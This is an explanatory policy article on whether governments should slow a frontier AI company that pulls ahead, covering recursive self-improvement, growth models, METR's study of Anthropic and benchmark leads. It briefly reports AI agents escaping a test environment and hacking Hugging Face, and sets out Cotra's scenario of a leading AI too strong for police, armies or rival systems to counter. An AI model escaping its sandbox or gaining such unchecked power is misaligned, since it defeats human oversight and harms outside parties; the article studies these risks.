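# Whether governments should slow an AI company that pulls ahead, and when safety failures justify stepping in

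## The question and the argument behind it

Whether a government should be able to slow an AI company that pulls ahead of its rivals became a prominent question in AI policy during 2026. People who favour such a power fear that one developer's lead could help it extend that lead until nobody can catch up, and they doubt that companies can police the safety of what they build. Opponents worry that officials may restrain the wrong company or use the power for their own ends, and that a slowed leader may be overtaken by a less careful company.

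### Frontier developers and their internal models

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The leader is the one whose best model, released or not, is the most capable at a given time. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin counts four top companies in the United States: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's xAI. Meta and Microsoft also have large AI operations, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. The debate is more about companies than single models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier rules should likewise cover large developers, whatever model they are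 training.

Building a frontier model takes months. In pretraining, computers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, until it predicts text well. In later stages, developers reward it for completing tasks. Training runs can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. After training, the company tests the model and builds safeguards against misuse before it sells access.

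A company's own staff can use a model before it is released. An internal model is one that a company uses itself but has not released, and it may be well ahead of anything a customer can buy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statements that its staff used the Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development, and that it raised their productivity fourfold on average. The paper uses a wider term that also covers released models when they do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released.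 One internal version of Claude had just produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

Outsiders see little of the AI systems that companies deploy internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on the subject, describes these as the systems that AI researchers at large understand least, and it acknowledges large gaps in its own information for the same reason. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what developers must disclose about the models themselves.

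### Leads, market share and safety governance

People often say a company is "ahead" without saying in what sense. One sense is its calendar lead, the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

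A capability lead is the difference between what the leader's and the rival's models can do on the same day. If one company's model can finish a research task that takes a skilled person a week, while its rival's can manage only tasks that take a day, that difference is a capability lead, whether the rival needs two months or two years to close it. If both companies follow the same path, the capability lead equals the progress the leader made during the months by which it is ahead, so it widens when progress speeds up, even if the calendar lead stays fixed. In an extreme case described by Chan and colleagues, AI takes over all AI research, and research keeps producing progress at the rates they cite with no other bottleneck. A year of progress at today's pace would then eventually take about five weeks, and a rival five weeks behind would trail by as much as a rival a year behind does now.

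Market share is a company's portion of sales or users, and it can differ from both kinds of lead. The internal Claude model that proved the Riemann hypothesis had no paying users, so it added to Anthropic's capability but not to its market share. Commentators switch between these measures. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls Anthropic the company that is winning the race, but gives commercial evidence: two profitable quarters in a row and preparations for a stock market listing.

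Internal safety governance means the policies, tests, boards and staff a company uses to decide whether a model is safe to train, use or release. For example, Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. A safety setback is an incident, a failed test, or a broken or weakened commitment that casts doubt on a company's internal safety governance. OpenAI had one in July 2026, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

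### The four premises

The case for a power to slow the leader rests on four premises.

1. A lead can become self-reinforcing, meaning that the lead itself speeds the leader's progress relative to its rivals.
2. The leader's internal safety governance can fail without rivals, customers or courts correcting it.
3. Slowing the leader would remove more risk than it adds.
4. Government can do this with tolerable error and abuse.

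The mechanism behind a self-reinforcing lead is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. The models' role ranges from assisting human researchers to replacing them. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. The companion summary, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, warns that this could turn modest capability leads into decisive ones, between companies as well as between states. But for a lead to reinforce itself, the company with the better model has to gain more from it than the companies just behind gain from theirs. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry, and if every frontier developer speeds up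 equally, a three-month lead remains three months.

Failures of safety governance are easier to believe in because companies report them. The dispute is over whether anyone corrects them. Customers can complain about a product they use, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that this pressure vanishes when a company keeps the system to itself, even though decisions about internal systems shape every later product. Rivals know little more than customers do. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. Still, outsiders can correct a company, at least when it gives them access. Charnock and colleagues recount how a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator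 of AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

A company may also correct itself. OpenAI says, in a statement reported by NDTV Profit, that it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, and that the pause hurt it against competitors. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Both accounts come from the companies, and Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. They still count against any version of the argument that assumes commercial pressure always keeps companies from slowing down.

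Whether slowing the leader reduces risk depends on how the other companies respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so a slower leader might mean slower followers. But Amodei also argues that a careful company can move the others towards better practices, and that it has more influence when it leads. A restraint that put a less scrupulous company in first place would forfeit that influence, if it exists. It would also take away the leader's extra time for caution, because a company three months ahead can spend six weeks on safety and still be in front.

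The last premise is that the damage officials might do with the power to intervene is tolerable compared with the danger it averts. They could err by restraining a sound company or overlooking a dangerous one. They could also abuse the power by punishing a company for its politics or favouring a competitor. No regulator avoids all of these failures, so the premise does not require that. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objected to Amodei's proposals on this ground. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei devotes pages to constraining AI and none to constraining the officials with a kill switch.

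### Two arguments and four cases

The premises combine two arguments that can each be made without the other. Chan and colleagues treat the underlying dangers, the loss of human control over AI and the erosion of checks on power, as separate risks.

The power argument starts from a self-reinforcing lead. Chan and colleagues write that checks between companies, states and branches of government "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out ...". A company could pass every safety test and still escape those checks, so the argument applies to careful and reckless leaders alike. OpenAI endorses part of this argument. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's heads Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, and a passage quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future* rejects a race with a sole winner.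 OpenAI has an interest in that view whenever it is not in the lead.

The safety argument rests on failed governance, whatever a company's rank. OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face in July if the company had been in third place. Rank matters only insofar as capability does. Amodei worried that more capable agents, if just as badly misaligned (pursuing aims their makers did not intend), could have caused catastrophic damage. That is a reason to watch the most capable models most closely, but it gives little reason to exempt a company whose models are three months behind.

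Crossing the two considerations yields four cases.

| | Sound safety governance | Failed safety governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Only the power argument applies | Both arguments apply |
| **Follower** | Neither argument applies | Only the safety argument applies |

The table can be used to test any proposed restraint. A rule that binds only the leading company restrains a careful leader and misses a careless follower. A rule triggered by a safety setback does the reverse. Only a leader with failed governance falls under both arguments, and a policy designed for that company may go wrong in the other three cases. A restraint can also move companies between rows, because a follower will overtake a leader that is slowed for long enough, and that follower may have worse controls.

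Real companies are hard to place in the table. A company's safety governance can be sound in one department and poor in another, and outsiders cannot be certain which company leads because developers may keep their most capable models internal.

### Slowing, regulating and stopping

Slowing one company means limiting its progress while its rivals continue. A government might forbid the leading company from starting a new training run until others catch up, or order a company to pause development after a serious failure while it fixes its controls.

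Most participants in the debate use "pacing" to mean slowing all frontier developers by deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. One method is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Another is to devote less computing power to developing new models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes how companies might do this and use the rest of their computing power to serve customers with existing models or do safety research.

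Regulation need not slow companies much beyond the time compliance takes. For example, a law can require them to report how far AI has automated their research, submit to audits, or admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access close to an employee's. Regulation becomes harder to distinguish from slowing when a regulator can withhold permission. Amodei wants government to have the authority to block models that fail independent safety tests. Such a law would bind every frontier developer, but each refusal would slow one company because its model failed a test, whatever its position relative to competitors.

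Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders favor stopping altogether. Their bill would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei never says whether a pause would be acceptable if it included everybody.

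### How company heads came to ask for limits

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the pressure for a slowdown to April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The attack on Hugging Face came to light on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that a week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary.

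By early September some insiders had gone further. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On 12 September Amodei called for pacing, citing the summer's faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for binding rules, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep AI under human control. Yet eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen could point to no new law (*AI leaders beg*, 2026).

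All of these executives asked for limits on every company. Martin describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would accept a slowdown but none will go first for fear that a rival would take advantage. A rule that slowed only the leader would make it lose ground to rivals, which common limits are supposed to prevent. Critics think the executives' preference is self-interested. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. He argues that large developers can absorb the plan's fixed costs and startups cannot. Karpf objects that the man asking to set the pace of AI development runs the leading company, and equal limits do tend to keep the leader ahead.

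## How a lead could become self-reinforcing

Recursive self-improvement can speed up a frontier developer without widening its lead, because its rivals use the same process with models that are only slightly worse.

### The research loop

Much of the work of improving a model is repetitive. A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs an experiment on a small model, and adds the change to the next big training run if the results are good. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up some training code, Claude Opus 4 made it run three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it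 run four times as fast.

Claude has also designed experiments. In one, Claude agents tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the performance gap between the two models in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

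Claude is weakest at judging what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked several models for a better next step. Another Claude, with access to how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 percent of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its own model judged the last one.

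The loop closes when a company uses a discovery to build its next model. A better training method yields a more capable model from the same computing power, and researchers can use that model in their next round of work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development by September. The company uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervise.

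The steps that AI does not speed up limit how much faster the whole process can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole can go at most 1/(1 − f) times faster. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, uses this reasoning to argue that if coding is half the job and the other half is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double the output. If AI makes 90 percent of the work instantaneous, the limit is a tenfold speed-up, and at 99 percent it is a hundredfold, so the last few tasks left to humans make a very large difference. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because Claude came to produce more code than the company's staff could review.

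### Revenue, computing power, talent and data

Other advantages build up over months or years. A better model attracts customers, whose payments buy computing power for larger experiments and training runs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel and puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. But a commercial lead can be lost. OpenAI had the larger business for years, yet Anthropic grew faster with less money to spend on chips.

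This loop also conflicts with the research loop. A chip that is serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time, and a model that a company keeps to itself earns no revenue. Investors can pay for chips before the revenue arrives for a while, but data centres still take a long time to build.

Talented researchers tend to want to work with the best models and the most computing power, so a leader should find hiring easier. But it may also lose people, as Anthropic lost Jacob Coxon over its safety record, and departing researchers carry ideas to their next employer. Talent should count for less as AI does more of the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, doubts that Anthropic could have achieved its recent speed-up by hiring more people, however many.

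User data helps because a company can find its model's failures in conversations and coding sessions and turn them into training tasks. The benefit probably diminishes quickly. Once a company has seen millions of people ask for help with a spreadsheet, it learns little from the next million, and every large developer has many users. Long, difficult work by agents may be an exception, because failures there are rarer and more informative, and a company with better agents would see more of them.

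### Two companies three months apart

A simple model can show when a lead widens. Suppose two companies follow exactly the same path, one three months behind the other. Let A stand for capability, and let it grow according to

dA/dt = A^p

where the exponent p expresses how strongly present capability feeds further progress. (A constant in front of A^p would only set the time scale.) Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, A^(p − 1), and whether that rate rises or falls with A decides what happens to the ratio between the companies.

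If p is below 1, a more capable company grows more slowly in percentage terms, so the ratio shrinks towards 1, but the absolute gap can still grow. For example, if p = 0.5 and the leader starts at 100 and its rival at 77, then eleven months later, at the speed used in the table below, they are at 213 and 178. The gap has risen from 23 to 35, while the ratio has fallen from 1.31 to 1.20.

If p equals 1, both companies grow by the same percentage each month, so the ratio between them stays constant. If p is above 1, the leader always grows by a larger percentage, and the ratio grows without limit.

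For p = 2, the equation has the solution A = 1/(T − t), where T is the blow-up point, the date at which the formula gives infinite capability. A leader s months from T has capability 1/s, and a rival three months behind has 1/(s + 3), so the leader's capability is 1 + 3/s times the rival's. This ratio is 1.25 when the leader is 12 months from T, 2 at three months and 4 at one month. Real capability cannot become infinite, so the equation must fail before T.

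The table compares different exponents. In each case the leader starts out growing at the same rate, about 8 percent a month.

| Exponent p | Leader's capability divided by rival's, at the start | The same ratio 11 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 4.00 |

The calendar lead is three months in every row, at the start and at the end. Even with p = 2, the rival reaches each level of capability exactly three months after the leader, but how much the leader can do in those three months changes. The equation therefore supports the claim that the leader becomes far more powerful temporarily, but not the claim that rivals can never reach the leader's current level. The calendar lead can lengthen only if the leader has something its rivals will lack even when their models are as good, such as more chips.

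The model simplifies by assuming that both companies have the same resources, that neither can copy the other, and that neither runs short of computing power. It treats capability as a single number, although one company's AI may be better at mathematics and another's at biology. It also keeps p fixed, while in practice p could rise as AI takes over the remaining human tasks and fall as the easy discoveries run out. Finally, it omits companies' decisions, such as a leader's choice to spend six weeks on security.

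### When a short lead becomes a large one

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. While progress is steady, a gap that small leaves their products fairly interchangeable. But if AI then speeds up AI research enormously, Cotra argued, a company slightly ahead when AI matches people at that research could soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

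In Cotra's scenario, the police, the army and rival AI systems might then all be too weak to counter the leader's AI, Claude, and governments would have to rely on Claude itself for protection against it. If the company kept its best systems internal, it might use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Cotra would respond partly by making companies sell the models they use internally. The argument doesn't require the company's lead to grow in calendar time, but it does require AI progress to accelerate steeply, and Cotra makes the conclusion depend heavily on how fast that progress becomes.

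Progress can become steep because the growth rate keeps rising, as it does when p is above 1, or because it jumps once. With p = 1 and growth of 8 percent a month, a three-month lead is worth a factor of 1.28. If each company's growth rate suddenly triples and then stays constant, the same lead becomes worth a factor of 2.1. Growth doesn't explode in this case, and the ratio between the companies stops increasing once the rival has made the same jump.

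Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has tried to estimate whether progress would keep accelerating after AI took over AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement enlarges the AI research workforce by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. If r is below 1, progress slows.

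Their r can be converted into the p of the two-company model. If AI does all the research and its effort is proportional to the level of software, then p = 2 − 1/r. An r of 1 gives a p of 1, and p reaches 2 only if ideas never get harder to find. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a central value for r of about 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central value gives a p of about 1.17. This is the third row of the table, where the ratio hardly changes in eleven months. Across the full range of r, p runs from below 1 to about 1.7.

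So p = 2 illustrates the mechanism well but is a poor forecast. If Forethought's central estimate is right, most of the danger in a three-month lead would come from the jump in speed when AI takes over the research, rather than from the compounding afterwards. The estimate of r is based on past software progress made by people, and nobody knows whether an AI workforce would get the same returns.

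### Whether front-runners try harder

Companies also choose how hard to compete, which the equation leaves out. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied two firms that each spend effort to shift the gap between them. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profits. If the firms fight a price war only when they are equal, the leader would lose more from a return to equality than the follower would gain, so the leader works harder and the gap grows. When combined profits are highest at equality, the gap tends to close. Differences in the firms' costs of effort can outweigh either tendency.

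Frontier AI looks like the price-war case in that the leading products are close substitutes, so a company that pulled well ahead could charge much more. That gives the leader a reason to invest heavily, and its stronger models may let it make the same progress with less research effort. But a follower also needs less effort if it can see which approach worked, and the AI race has at least four serious American competitors, while the economists' model has two.

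*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) explains how a market can settle on one product by chance. Customers with different tastes arrive in random order, and each purchase makes the product more useful to later buyers. If one product gets far enough ahead, even customers who would naturally prefer the other choose it, and the market may lock in the option that would have been worse in the long run. In Arthur's model, chance decides the market only if returns to adoption keep increasing.

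This kind of lock-in applies more to market share than to capability. A business that has built its software around one company's agents may hesitate to switch, but customers who find ChatGPT and Claude interchangeable can leave either. An internal model has no outside adopters to lock in. Arthur's mechanism could strengthen the revenue loop and help pay for chips, but it gives no reason to expect a company's research to speed up.

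### METR's study of Anthropic

The best public evidence on the research loop comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic supplied internal test scores, figures on training and staffing, and surveys, and about 15 key employees gave interviews. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it considered it too sensitive.

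METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

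METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people and did little research wholly on its own. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

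*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the index estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. That fall could mean that rivals had sped up less than Anthropic, as a self-reinforcing lead would require. It could equally reflect a different baseline, and the pooled figure does not show which explanation is right. METR warned that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

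In informal polls, employees gave far higher numbers, putting their gain from the best internal model at about 12 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company to the same degree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier poll. It argued that if the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy to trade its AI tools for technical employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, which it judged very unlikely.

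Cotra worked in the opposite direction, from doubled progress back to the gain in labour that it would require. The steps are as follows.

1. Capability grows through better methods and through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
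3. Faster research uses up easy discoveries sooner, so after several months the requirement is higher still, perhaps ten times.

Ten times is close to what the employees estimated, though Cotra stresses that substantially more or less is plausible. The calculation also implies that a gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in capability. Suppose a leader and a rival have equal computing power, but the leader's AI helps its researchers twice as much as the rival's does. Suppose also that methods and training compute each normally contribute half of progress. On Cotra's assumptions, the leader's methods then improve about 1.4 times as fast as the rival's, and its overall progress is only about 20 percent faster.

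Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who accepted many of the conclusions, defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. If that reason is sincere, part of Anthropic's speed-up rests on knowledge that its rivals lack and could use.

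Some employees of rival companies were unconvinced, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who both wrote in a personal capacity. The sceptics complained of a lack of empirical rigour or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its capabilities. The redactions make the complaint about rigour hard to answer, and the one about spending overlaps with a serious objection from Dean Ball.

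In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report called a speed-up above that factor plausible, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. The company explained that it had relied on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

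A doubling at one company is strong evidence that the loop runs, and weak evidence about who benefits, because the study covered only Anthropic.

### OpenAI's record

On 22 November, OpenAI published its own data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, which gives the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

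Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Prediction normally gets harder to improve as it gets better, so an acceleration this large is surprising.

The factor of seven is uncertain. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The metric also leaves out any improvement made after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite nearly three years of progress between them, most of which came from later training and from teaching models to reason. Part of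 the apparent acceleration may therefore come from OpenAI returning to pretraining improvements it had neglected.

OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the turn mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and only "in a smaller part to automation", although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. A company can evidently speed up a great deal through ordinary research and investment. But Pachocki expects automation's share to grow, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

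The two companies' records cannot show which is accelerating faster, because one tracks an index of finished models and the other tracks loss on private code. Pachocki wants developers to adopt perplexity, which is equivalent to this loss, as a shared measure. They would first have to agree on a common set of text, because scores are hard to compare between models trained on different material.

### Weak and strong recursion

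Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for entity-based regulation and now works at OpenAI, thinks people read too much into such figures. In the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, Ball distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and develops its successor autonomously. Ball regards weak recursion as the historical norm and finds almost no evidence of the strong kind at Anthropic or OpenAI. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people do most of the specifying.

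The companies' own descriptions mostly agree. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Weak recursion can still be fast, and Ball accepts that within about a year it could bring the fastest increase in capabilities so far. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

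Weak recursion is enough in principle for Cotra's argument, which depends on how much progress the leader can make in the months it is ahead, not on whether people still choose the experiments. But Amdahl's law limits the speed-up while people are involved. If they still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times faster. Strong recursion would remove that limit and leave computing power as the main one, so the change from weak to strong recursion could produce the sudden jump that makes a short lead dangerous.

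Weak recursion can lengthen a leader's calendar lead, and so make it self-reinforcing in the fuller sense, only when something keeps the rival from repeating the leader's steps after a fixed delay. In the earlier example, the leader's AI gives its researchers twice as much help as the rival's, so the leader progresses about 20 percent faster. If the rival never got equally good tools, it would fall roughly two and a half months further behind over a year. If it got them three months later and then sped up in the same way, it would stay three months behind.

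Computing power could plausibly make a lead self-reinforcing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Ball replies that AI agents that write code and design experiments run on inference compute, the computing power for using models after training, and that every frontier company has expanded it enormously. Ball finds this reassuring because the capital a company can raise then limits how far it can use AI to improve AI. But this limit would also favour whichever company can afford the most chips. The research loop would then depend on the revenue loop, and a company that led in both could stay ahead of a rival with equally good ideas.

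## How large leads are and what lets rivals catch up

No company has pulled away from the rest in released models, which suggests that a lead at the frontier does not yet do much to help a company extend it.

### Who has led since 2023

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps the longest record, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, Epoch AI can infer how hard each test is and give models more credit for doing well on harder ones. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index began, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, by METR's measure.

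Epoch AI's list of record-setting models shows nine changes of leader between March 2023 and June 2026, all among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI still held first place for about 86 percent of that time, because it never took more than 12 weeks to regain it. Some of the changes may be noise. For example, Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 162.5 points against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but the 90 percent interval for each score extends about three points either way. The only wide margin came in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points. It was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering.

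The same data show how long other companies took to match OpenAI's records.

| OpenAI's model | Score | First model from another company to match it | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 11.6 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3.4 |
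| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3.2 |

GPT-4's lead of nearly a year remains the longest. o3 led for seven months, but only narrowly after the first 12 weeks, when xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it.

The lead has changed at least twice more since June. Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic retook the lead in November with Fable 5.2.

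Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, publishes an Intelligence Index that also combines several tests. The tests change between versions, so the index is better for comparing new models than for measuring progress over years. Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 first in April with 60 points, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which tied at 57. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had taken first place with 65, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On Epoch's index, Anthropic overtook OpenAI rather than Google.

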